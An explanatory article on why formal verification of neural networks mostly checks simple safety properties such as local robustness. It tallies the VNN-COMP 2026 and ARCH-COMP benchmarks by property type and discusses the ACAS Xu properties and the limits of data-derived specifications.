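# Why formal verification of neural networks checks mostly simple safety properties

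## What it means to verify a property of a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs, or too many to run. The goal comes from work on ordinary software. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short factorial routine always stops and gives the right answer, and Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, presents proofs about networks as a continuation of that reasoning. Programs called verifiers now search for such proofs automatically, and they have had an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank thirteen entrants in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

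Turing had a complete definition of what his routine should compute, but nobody has one for recognising a cat. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could define mathematically when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network. Researchers therefore prove partial statements that any acceptable network should satisfy. According to Albarghouthi, the one they have studied most is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the answer. Part of its appeal is that it suits almost any classifier.

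### The network and the question

For a verifier, a network is a function f that takes a vector of real numbers to another vector of real numbers. It consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to the result. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Bollig gives a network small enough to read:

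max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise. Most trained networks can't be understood by reading their formulas like this, but in every ReLU network, as in this example, each unit has two linear pieces. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions, and within each region f is a linear function plus a constant.

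A property usually has two parts: a precondition P, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q, which describes acceptable outputs. The standard verification question, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state it, is whether

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails. For example, suppose f(x) = x + 1, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is f(x) ≤ 1. The input 0.1 satisfies the precondition but gives 1.1, so the property is false.

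Real properties often look almost as simple. One much-studied network advises an aircraft on how to avoid a collision by computing a score for each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the manoeuvre with the lowest score. One property that Albarghouthi reproduces requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1500 when the aircraft is flying fast and a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet away. Both P and Q are simple bounds on numbers. The property does not require doing nothing to have the lowest score.

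### Three verdicts

Given a network and a property, a verifier reports that the property holds, produces a counterexample, or returns "unknown", often because it ran out of time. In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample. Queries in VNN-LIB, the standard text format, describe the inputs and outputs that would violate the property, and the property holds if no such combination exists.

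Of the two definite answers, a counterexample is easier for an outsider to check, because anyone can run the network on it. A claim of proof relies on the tool's own reasoning, and for most benchmark problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. Ladner and colleagues report that when two tools in the competition disagree, the one claiming a violation must supply a counterexample that works. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

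*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, since a true property has no counterexamples, but its answer of "true" doesn't prove the property. Formal verification requires soundness, and many tools trade some completeness for speed.

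Soundness in this sense usually concerns f as a function on real numbers, whereas a deployed network computes with limited precision. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double-precision arithmetic, rounding downwards. The result is 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the 1 is added last. A different order of operations on a different chip can thus produce a different output, and a theorem about the real-valued f does not automatically cover the program that people run. Competition organisers face the same problem when a counterexample lies almost exactly on the boundary of a property. Under the 2026 rules, the counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly. If its output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the organisers let the tool that submitted it keep its points and do not penalise a rival that claims a proof.

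### How a verifier finds a proof

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show the main techniques. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. (The function is the distance between x₁ and x₂, so it is true, but a verifier has only the weights to go on.)

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation. It pushes a lower and an upper bound through the network, one operation at a time:

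- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and so does x₂ − x₁.
- ReLU turns each of these intervals into [0, 1].
- The sum of the two lies in [0, 2].

Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method fails to prove the property, but it has not found a counterexample either. The output could reach 2 only if x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ were both equal to 1, which is impossible, but interval arithmetic does not track how the two quantities depend on each other. The interval [0, 2] is an over-approximation, a set that contains every true output and some values that never occur. The method is sound because a bound that contains every true output cannot miss a violation. It is incomplete because the extra values can include a violation that no actual input produces. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this result a false alarm.

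Case splitting gives a bound tight enough to prove the property. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂ and the second outputs 0, so f = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, so f is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole square, so the property holds everywhere on it. The bound is exact because f(1, 0) = 1. The same point would refute the stricter property that the output is at most 0.9.

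A verifier can also split the input set instead of the units. Cutting the square in half at x₁ = 0.5 and running interval arithmetic on each half gives an upper bound of 1.5 on both, which is just enough. Cutting the square into quarters lowers the bound to 1.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the method behind the leading verifiers, which carries linear functions of the input through the network in place of bare numbers. For z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 never falls below ReLU(z). Using it for both units gives

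f(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the property follows in one pass. The dependence that interval arithmetic lost has survived in the formulas.

Larger networks are rarely this easy to verify, and linear bounds can also be loose. Current tools then combine bounding and splitting in a method called branch and bound. The tool first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose to settle it, the tool splits the problem, either by dividing the input set or by fixing the sign of one unit's input, and computes new bounds for each part. It reports a proof once every part has passed, and a counterexample as soon as it finds one in any part. For ReLU networks with linear conditions, this recovers completeness in principle, because there are only finitely many combinations of signs. But with k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. *Neural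 Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which tools try to prune with heuristics.

### Local robustness

Local robustness is the property that all inputs within a small distance of one reference input receive the same label as the reference. A classifier has one output per label, and the largest output determines the label it assigns. Call the reference input x̂ and its label c, and write fⱼ(x) for the output that belongs to label j. The property is then

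for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f_c(x) ≥ fⱼ(x) for every label j

where ‖x − x̂‖ is commonly the largest change in any single coordinate. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets each of the 784 pixels become lighter or darker by up to 0.1, independently of the others.

This has the P-implies-Q form. The precondition is that x lies in a small box around x̂, and the postcondition is that output c is at least as large as the rest. Because x̂ is fixed beforehand, running the network on it once gives a constant c, and only x varies. Szász and colleagues simplify the problem further by adding a linear layer that computes the differences f_c(x) − fⱼ(x). The verifier then has to show that none of these differences falls below zero, which is the same kind of numerical bound as in the two-unit example.

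A proof of local robustness applies to only one reference image and one ε, so a benchmark with 100 images contains 100 separate verification problems. The proof also does not show that the network's label is correct. A network that labels a particular 7 as a 1 throughout the box is still locally robust there.

### Systems that run over time

So far the network has run once and stopped. Many of the networks that engineers most want to verify are controllers, which run again and again and whose outputs affect their own later inputs. The controller and the physical system it steers form a closed loop:

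x(t+1) = g(x(t), f(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the system's state at step t, f is the network that computes a control action from that state, and g gives the next state.

For example, let x be the temperature of a heated room in degrees Celsius, with 10 degrees outdoors. At each step, the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the outdoor temperature, and the controller, a network with a single ReLU unit, adds 0.5 · ReLU(22 − x) degrees of heat. For any temperature up to 22 degrees, this gives x(t+1) = 0.4 · x(t) + 12, so the temperature approaches 20 degrees.

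The *reachable set* consists of all the states that can arise from a given set of starting points. If the room starts anywhere between 15 and 22 degrees, its temperature is between 18 and 20.8 degrees after one step and between 19.2 and 20.32 after two. Exact reachable sets are rarely this easy to compute, so verifiers generally compute an over-approximation instead, with the same risk of false alarms as before.

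An *invariant* is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. The band from 18 to 22 degrees is an invariant because one step takes every temperature in it to a temperature between 19.2 and 20.8 degrees. Checking that one step therefore proves that a room that starts in the band stays in it at all later times.

A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, for instance that the room never gets hotter than 25 degrees. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, in this case when the thermometer reads 26. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition that every infinite run violating the property has a finite beginning, every continuation of which also violates it.

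A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the room reaches a temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. No finite run is enough to show that the property fails, because the room may still warm up later, however long it has been cold. Formally, every finite run can be extended to one that satisfies the property.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. If a room has to reach 19 degrees within two steps, any violation is visible at step two. Akinwande and colleagues check whether, within a fixed number of steps, every run enters a goal set and no run enters an unsafe set. Both requirements are safety properties under the definition above, because reaching the goal has a deadline.

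A *hyperproperty* relates two or more runs of a system. Monotonicity, for example, requires that if two identical rooms follow the same rule and one starts warmer, it never becomes the colder of the two. Observing only one room could not show a violation. Fairness has the same structure. Bollig writes it as a formula requiring the network to give the same decision to any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. Unlike the reference image in local robustness, neither applicant is fixed beforehand, so the verifier has to consider all such pairs.

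This literature also uses "invariance" to mean that a function's output stays the same when its input changes in some specified way. Bollig defines permutation invariance as the requirement that reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged, and a label that stays the same under small perturbations is invariant in this sense too. An invariant of a closed loop, by contrast, is a region that confines the state. The band from 18 to 22 degrees is an invariant even though the temperature and the heating both keep changing inside it.

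Local robustness is nevertheless a safety property. We can treat one evaluation of the network as a run that starts at an input x in the box around x̂, takes a single step to the output f(x), and stops. The bad states are the outputs in which some label other than c scores highest. Any violation is visible after that one step, and the counterexample x is its starting point. The same reasoning applies to every property of the form P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), whatever P and Q contain. The standard verification question is therefore whether a one-step system is safe. It cannot express a liveness property, because the run has no later step at which the required event could still happen.

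## Which properties are checked today

Anyone can test the claim that verification covers a narrow range of properties by counting the properties in the problems that the field's competitions publish. VNN-COMP 2026 had 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in total. Ladner and colleagues define an instance as one network with one property and one timeout. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Proposers choose the problems partly for their difficulty, and each has to finish within a time limit, so they are not a random sample of the field. But they are recent, and most come with a description of the property.

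### The VNN-COMP 2026 tally

The organisers group the benchmarks by network architecture, so this report classifies them by property below. The classification follows the proposers' descriptions, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce for 23 of the 30 benchmarks.

| Kind of property | Benchmarks, with instances | Benchmarks | Instances | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to perturbation | safenlp (1,080), cifar100 (200), tinyimagenet (200), vit (200), cora (180), metaroom (100), dist_shift (72), yolo (72), challenging_certified_training (60), traffic_signs_recognition (45), vggnet16 (18) | 11 | 2,227 | 62% |
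| Limits on the output over an input region | acasxu (186), ml4acopf (69), linearizenn (60), cgan (21) | 4 | 336 | 9% |
| Closed-loop certificate | lsnc_relu (80), cersyve (12) | 2 | 92 | 3% |
| Several kinds in one benchmark | nn4sys (194), relusplitter (120), collins_rul_cnn (62) | 3 | 376 | 10% |
| Synthetic test of verifiers | sat_relu (100), soundnessbench (60), tllverifybench (32) | 3 | 192 | 5% |
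| No description | malbeware (150), adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear (50), isomorphic_acasxu (50), monotonic_acasxu (50), smart_turn_multimodal (50), cctsdb_yolo (39), collins_aerospace (6) | 7 | 395 | 11% |
| Total | | 30 | 3,618 | 100% |

Seven of the eleven robustness benchmarks, with 903 instances between them, test ordinary local robustness of an image classifier. The vggnet16 instances, for example, range from altering a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

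The remaining four robustness benchmarks alter the input differently or use a different criterion for whether the answer stays the same. In metaroom, the camera moves by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In dist_shift, a second network produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit. The yolo network detects objects, and it passes if at least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the same object. The safenlp inputs are vectors that represent sentences.

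The benchmarks that limit the output are more varied. The ten properties for acasxu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the earlier example, limit the scores or their order. In ml4acopf, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and its prediction must satisfy the grid's constraints to within a tolerance. In linearizenn, a controller for a taxiing aircraft must stay close to a simpler linear model. In cgan, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network's estimate of the distance from the picture must be close to the requested one.

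Monotonicity has no row because no described benchmark consists of it alone. It is part of nn4sys, which covers networks used inside databases and video streaming. One of these networks estimates how many records a database query will return, and monotonicity requires a larger estimate for a larger input. The other nn4sys properties bound the networks' prediction errors. Monotonicity is also part of collins_rul_cnn, whose networks predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. That benchmark also contains robustness properties and "if-then" properties, which require the prediction to fall in an expected range when the inputs do. Ladner and colleagues don't break down either benchmark's properties by kind. They also give no breakdown for relusplitter, which takes older instances and replaces each network with an equivalent one that is harder to verify. Its properties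 come from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks.

The synthetic benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. The sat_relu networks encode random logic problems with known answers, and soundnessbench contains counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. In tllverifybench, the verifier checks whether the output of a randomly generated network lies above or below a random number. This benchmark is grouped with the synthetic ones because nobody needs the property to hold. It could also count as a limit on the output, which would raise that row from 336 instances to 368.

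### Instances, benchmarks and hours

Almost half of the robustness instances come from safenlp. Without it, the share of instances that check robustness falls from 62% to 45% (1,147 of the remaining 2,538).

This imbalance is mostly due to running time. The competition rules limit the sum of a benchmark's timeouts to six hours. The safenlp networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and the proposers allow 20 seconds per instance, so 1,080 instances use up exactly six hours. The vggnet16 benchmark also uses six hours, but it has only 18 instances, and its network has 138 million parameters. A benchmark may therefore have many instances only because each one is quick to run.

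Counting benchmarks avoids this effect and matches the competition's scoring, which gives every benchmark the same weight. Robustness accounts for 11 of the 30 benchmarks (37%), or 48% of the 23 with descriptions. Adding up the timeouts instead gives robustness about 60 of the 147.5 hours, or 41%. Robustness is the largest kind of property by all three measures, but it has a majority only when counting instances.

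None of these measures counts the different requirements people have written. ACAS Xu has ten properties but 186 instances, because four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each. The 200 cifar100 instances all apply a single template to 100 images on each of two networks. Counting instances therefore makes ACAS Xu look slightly less varied than cifar100, when it is actually more varied.

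The tally can also understate how much robustness checking is done. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, proposed the challenging_certified_training benchmark after running 60,000 local robustness queries on six image classifiers. He selected 60 of them for the competition, including many that a leading verifier had not settled within 1,000 seconds.

The robustness share is somewhat uncertain because some benchmarks have no description. The largest of these is malbeware. Ladner and colleagues list it only as malware classification, as does *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It has 50 specifications, three networks and 150 instances, which would fit a robustness benchmark with 50 reference samples. If it is a robustness benchmark, the robustness share rises to 66%.

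Four more of the undescribed benchmarks exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, the 2026 revision of the query format. The names monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu suggest comparisons between two runs or two networks, both of which the new format supports. According to Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, version 1.0 assumes a single network with one input and one output, whereas version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and mark one as isomorphic to another.

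Counting instances by format version is cruder, but it does not depend on anyone's reading of the descriptions. Twenty-six benchmarks, with 3,418 instances, are available in version 1.0 of the format, so 94% of the competition's instances fit into a question about one network with one input and one output. Some may still involve comparisons, because researchers have got round the restriction by merging several models into one, as Roy and colleagues note. Even so, the 94% figure is probably better evidence of narrowness than the robustness share, since it also covers the output limits, the certificates and the synthetic tests.

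### Networks that control a physical system

VNN-COMP mainly covers networks in isolation. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for closed loops, called AINNCS. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools worked on the same 12 benchmarks as in the previous year. The list below sorts the benchmarks by specification.

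| Requirement within a time limit | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in a safe region or avoid an unsafe one | adaptive cruise control, VerticalCAS, double pendulum, airplane, attitude control, spacecraft docking | 6 |
| Be in a target region by, or during, a stated time | unicycle, single pendulum, quadrotor, cart-pole | 4 |
| Both | TORA, navigation | 2 |
| Anything else | none | 0 |

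In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the controlled car must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The unicycle, a simple model of a car, must enter a small target region within ten seconds. The navigation robot must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in its goal region at the end. TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, has one specification for staying safe and one for reaching a target, each for different controllers.

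A few of these could go in another row. For example, the single pendulum's angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. This could count as staying in a safe range, or as reaching one, since the pendulum can start outside it at 1.175 radians. Moving it to another row would not add a new kind of property.

Every specification has a time limit, from 0.4 seconds for one version of the double pendulum to 40 seconds for the docking spacecraft. Reaching a target by a deadline counts as a safety property, as explained earlier, so the specifications in all 12 benchmarks are safety properties. None of them compares two runs, involves a probability, or sets a requirement for a run that continues forever.

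The safe regions vary more. The docking spacecraft's speed limit rises with its distance from the other craft, and the cruise controller's safe distance grows with the car's own speed. The systems also vary widely, from a single pendulum with two state variables to an airplane and a quadrotor with twelve each.

A tool may prove only part of a specification. The specification for VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, covers every acceleration that the pilot might choose in response to the system's advice. Some tools cannot handle all these choices efficiently, so the benchmark allows them to fix one choice at each step. Sasaki and colleagues report results for CORA, one of the four tools, in two cases: when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and when the pilot always chooses the worst one. CORA proved the cart-pole property only for a smaller set of starting states,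 with each dimension reduced to 40% of its original size.

VNN-COMP does include claims about unlimited time, which underlie the 92 certificate instances in the first table. A certificate is a function over states that satisfies certain conditions at each state, and together those conditions imply a property of whole runs. The cersyve instances check whether a certificate respects the system's constraints and whether the region it describes is an invariant, using the same kind of one-step argument as the proof that the heated room stays in its temperature band. The lsnc_relu instances involve a Lyapunov function, which keeps falling, like stored energy, until the system settles. In both benchmarks, the proposers express the system's dynamics as part of a network, so the verifier checks an ordinary property of inputs and outputs. The two benchmarks have a combined time budget of 0.9 hours,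 less than 1% of the competition's total.

### How researchers describe the focus

Researchers' descriptions of the field largely match the tallies. Albarghouthi judged in 2021 that robustness was the most studied property, and that still fits the 2026 competition. Sasaki and colleagues write that most work concerns preconditions and postconditions of networks in isolation, and that reasoning about networks inside physical systems remains a key challenge.

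The cersyve paper notes that most existing benchmarks, such as MNIST, CIFAR and ACAS Xu, cover only small neighbourhoods of data points or part of the state space. A safety certificate has to satisfy its conditions everywhere in the state space. The small input sets are a different limitation from the one in the first table, because even a simple condition on the output is a much stronger guarantee when it holds for every possible state than when it holds in a small box around one image.

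Other proposers in the VNN-COMP report argue that verification has neglected generative networks, language, object detection and realistic distortions of images. They have a reason to say so, since a gap in the existing benchmarks helps justify a new one. Their complaints are mostly about which networks and inputs researchers study. The safenlp proposers brought language into the competition, but they chose to check that every point in a box receives the same label. The yolo and dist_shift proposers also chose robustness properties. Much of the competition's variety seems to come from applying familiar properties to new domains.

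### Wider research prototypes

Individual tools can handle more than the shared benchmarks require. The developers of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that finished fifth in VNN-COMP 2026, say its latest version covers graph networks, videos, fairness and changes to a network's weights. Graph networks and videos are again new domains, but fairness is a hyperproperty and so a different kind of requirement. Changes to the weights also raise a new question, because the network itself varies and not only its input. For larger networks, NNV can also produce probabilistic guarantees using conformal prediction, a statistical technique, but these are weaker than the proofs discussed so far.

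The developers of PyRAT, which finished third, extended it in 2026 to properties that relate several inputs or several networks. Cordeiro and colleagues list Vehicle and CAISAR as examples of languages for writing specifications at a higher level than VNN-LIB.

Some benchmarks outside the main competitions include richer properties. *NN4SysBench*, a collection of networks for computer systems, includes networks that control how fast a computer sends data over the internet, with properties that cover several time steps. An earlier version became the competition's nn4sys benchmark, but the 2026 competition's description of nn4sys mentions only database indexing, estimates of query size and video streaming.

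These examples show that some researchers can already state broader properties and try to verify them. They are weaker evidence of how well the methods work, because a capability that one team lists for its own tool has not been compared with rival tools in the way that performance on the standard problems has.

The shared benchmarks have started to change, though. All 25 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 competition returned in 2026, some in updated form, and five were added. One of the new benchmarks, challenging_certified_training, consists of local robustness properties for image classifiers. The other four are the ones that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

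## Where a property comes from when the behaviour was learned

Somebody has to state what the network should do before a verifier can run. For most learned tasks nobody has a complete rule, so Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that writing a proper specification of the inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task.

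The partial properties that people verify come from what engineers know about the inputs, what an application requires, or the labelled data alone. The source of a property largely determines what kind of property it is.

### Inputs that engineers understand

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have the best-known set of properties written by engineers. They are unusual because a complete rule for their behaviour exists. The system's developers treated encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and stored the resulting advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a proposed replacement for the table, 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

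Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The choice of network depends on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers divided into nine values. Each network outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict", which means doing nothing, and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

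Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its precondition is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

where ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ its relative heading in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. At these speeds the two aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second.

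The property translates each phrase of the English description into numbers. "Directly ahead" becomes a range of about 3.4 degrees to either side, and "towards" becomes a heading close to π, the exact opposite direction. The translation is slightly incomplete because headings run from −π to π, and the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 excludes a heading of −3.12, which is also almost head-on.

This translation is possible because the inputs are few and each has a physical meaning. A requirement about a pedestrian in a camera image cannot be translated this way, because no set of bounds on the brightness of individual pixels picks out the images that contain a pedestrian.

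The full set of properties, with the results that Katz and colleagues obtained from their verifier, Reluplex, is as follows.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not score highest | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
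| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" does not score lowest | 42 | 42 proofs |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | "Clear of conflict" does not score lowest | 42 | 42 proofs |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" scores lowest | 1 | Proof |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" scores lowest | 1 | Proof |
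| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn scores lowest | 1 | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" scores lowest | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" scores lowest | 1 | Proof |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" scores lowest | 1 | Proof |

Cordeiro and colleagues count nine properties and attribute them to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Even these experts did not always write properties that matched what they wanted. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so if that advice was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. But the counterexample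 to property 8 exposed a real error. The network's advice differed from the lookup table's, simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Property 3 also depends on context that its formula does not contain. Katz and colleagues did not apply it to the three networks for which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the loss of vertical separation was at least 60 seconds away, presumably because doing nothing is reasonable in that case. The annual competition runs the property on all 45 networks, so three of its instances test a requirement that they did not impose.

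The properties cover very little of the networks' behaviour. Forty of the 45 networks have no properties beyond the first four. If the ranges in property 7 represent the full input space, the preconditions of those four cover about one part in 5,000 of it, and property 3 alone covers about one part in 40 million. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since a head-on encounter matters more than most. None of the ten properties requires a network to agree with the lookup table everywhere, and none establishes that the advice keeps two aircraft apart over a whole encounter, which depends on the closed loop.

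### Requirements from an application

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed the collins_rul_cnn benchmark, whose three networks estimate the remaining life of a component such as a bearing or an engine. The networks take 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings from several successive times. Maintenance crews could use the estimates to replace parts as needed instead of on a fixed schedule. According to Ladner and colleagues, the company is interested in verification because aviation authorities must certify safety-critical functions and will want evidence that a network has no unintended functions.

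The benchmark contains three kinds of property:

- Robustness properties allow changes of 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 of the inputs and limit the effect on the estimate.
- Monotonicity properties shift the readings by 5% to 20% and require the estimate to move in the right direction.
- If-then properties specify ranges for the inputs and require the estimate to lie in an expected range.

The if-then properties are like those of ACAS Xu, because an engineer has to know which readings go with which remaining life. The direction of the effect in a monotonicity property also comes from engineers' knowledge of the application, presumably that a more worn component does not have more life left. But the benchmark defines monotonicity and robustness only near particular points, which a script picks at random from the test data. With hundreds of inputs, it would be hard to list all the relevant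 regions by hand.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Collins to find out which certification requirements such proofs could help to meet. They published their report, ForMuLA, in April 2023, with estimating remaining life as its industrial example. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* covers opportunities for using formal methods in the design assurance of machine-learning systems, particularly neural networks. In its announcement, EASA says that the report addresses objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. According to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, the finding was that formal methods are an efficient means of meeting certification objectives.

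The stability of a trained model is close to what this field calls robustness, which means that small changes to the input should have only small effects. The objective that EASA singles out for formal methods therefore requires little knowledge of the application. Regulators can ask for stability in any network, but someone has to work out the expected range for a bearing's remaining life. The same EASA page lists the test cases for MLEAP, another project on machine learning in aviation: transcribing speech in air traffic control, ACAS Xu, and inspecting aircraft from images. Only ACAS Xu has inputs for which engineers could write the kind of property in the table above.

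### Labelled examples as the specification

For images, speech and text, most properties come from the dataset. Each one requires the network to be locally robust around a labelled example. Geng and colleagues call this approach "data as specification". It requires no expert on digits or traffic signs, and a script can generate a property for every example, so it is easy to fill a benchmark with local robustness properties.

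The procedure still requires someone to choose the distance ε. Katz and colleagues tried it on one ACAS Xu network, with five arbitrary points and five distances. At three of the points, the network was robust at the largest distance, 0.1. At the other two, Reluplex found counterexamples at 0.05 but proved robustness at 0.025. Katz and colleagues concluded that people would have to set the acceptable threshold for each point individually, which again requires knowledge of the application.

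Ideally, a property would cover all the inputs that the network will receive in use and no others. Researchers call this set the data manifold. It is usually a small part of the input space, since most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it. But as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the manifold, so researchers usually approximate it with small regions around the training inputs. These regions are called balls, although with the distance measure used here they are boxes. A ball can wrongly include inputs that should have a different label, and the balls together can leave out most of the manifold.

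### Balls that contain a different digit

Suppose a ball of radius ε around an image of a 3 also contains an image that people read as a 5. Local robustness requires the network to label both as 3, so every network that satisfies the property mislabels the second image. The property is therefore sensible only if ε is smaller than ε*, the size of the smallest change to the reference image that makes people label it differently.

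In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether researchers had respected this limit. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with brightness values from 0 to 1, on which some networks were provably robust at ε = 0.4. For each of 100 test images, their program looked for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original by as much as ε permitted. One member of the team also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the same ε. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

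An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the images and the researcher on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%. Labelling errors can't account for these results, because all the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

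Tramèr and colleagues then ran a network with a formal guarantee on the altered images. Its developers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, the network gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the program, its output matched the original label in 96% of cases, as the guarantee would suggest, but matched the human labellers' answers in only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, it matched the human labellers' answers in only 12% of cases, close to the 10% expected from guessing randomly among ten digits.

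The proof was correct and the network satisfied the property, but the property required the wrong answer on many images. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the test set does not contain the altered images. A network can therefore do well on the test set by relying on features that people would not use. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 in MNIST fairly well, even after every pixel is changed by 0.4, but presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

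The objection disappears if the balls are small enough. When ε is below ε*, no image in the ball has a different human label. The competition's vit benchmark, for example, uses ε = 1/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can fool human labellers on that dataset, so their results cast little doubt on certificates at such small distances.

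They also found that a network trained for robustness at a conservative distance, ε = 0.2, agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on images altered by 0.3 or more. This is a good reason to choose training methods carefully, but it does not make a property with a small ε wrong.

Measuring similarity by a single distance has a deeper problem. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of size 19, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A limit of 19 allows both changes and a stricter limit excludes both, but a good classifier should ignore the noise and notice the pineapple.

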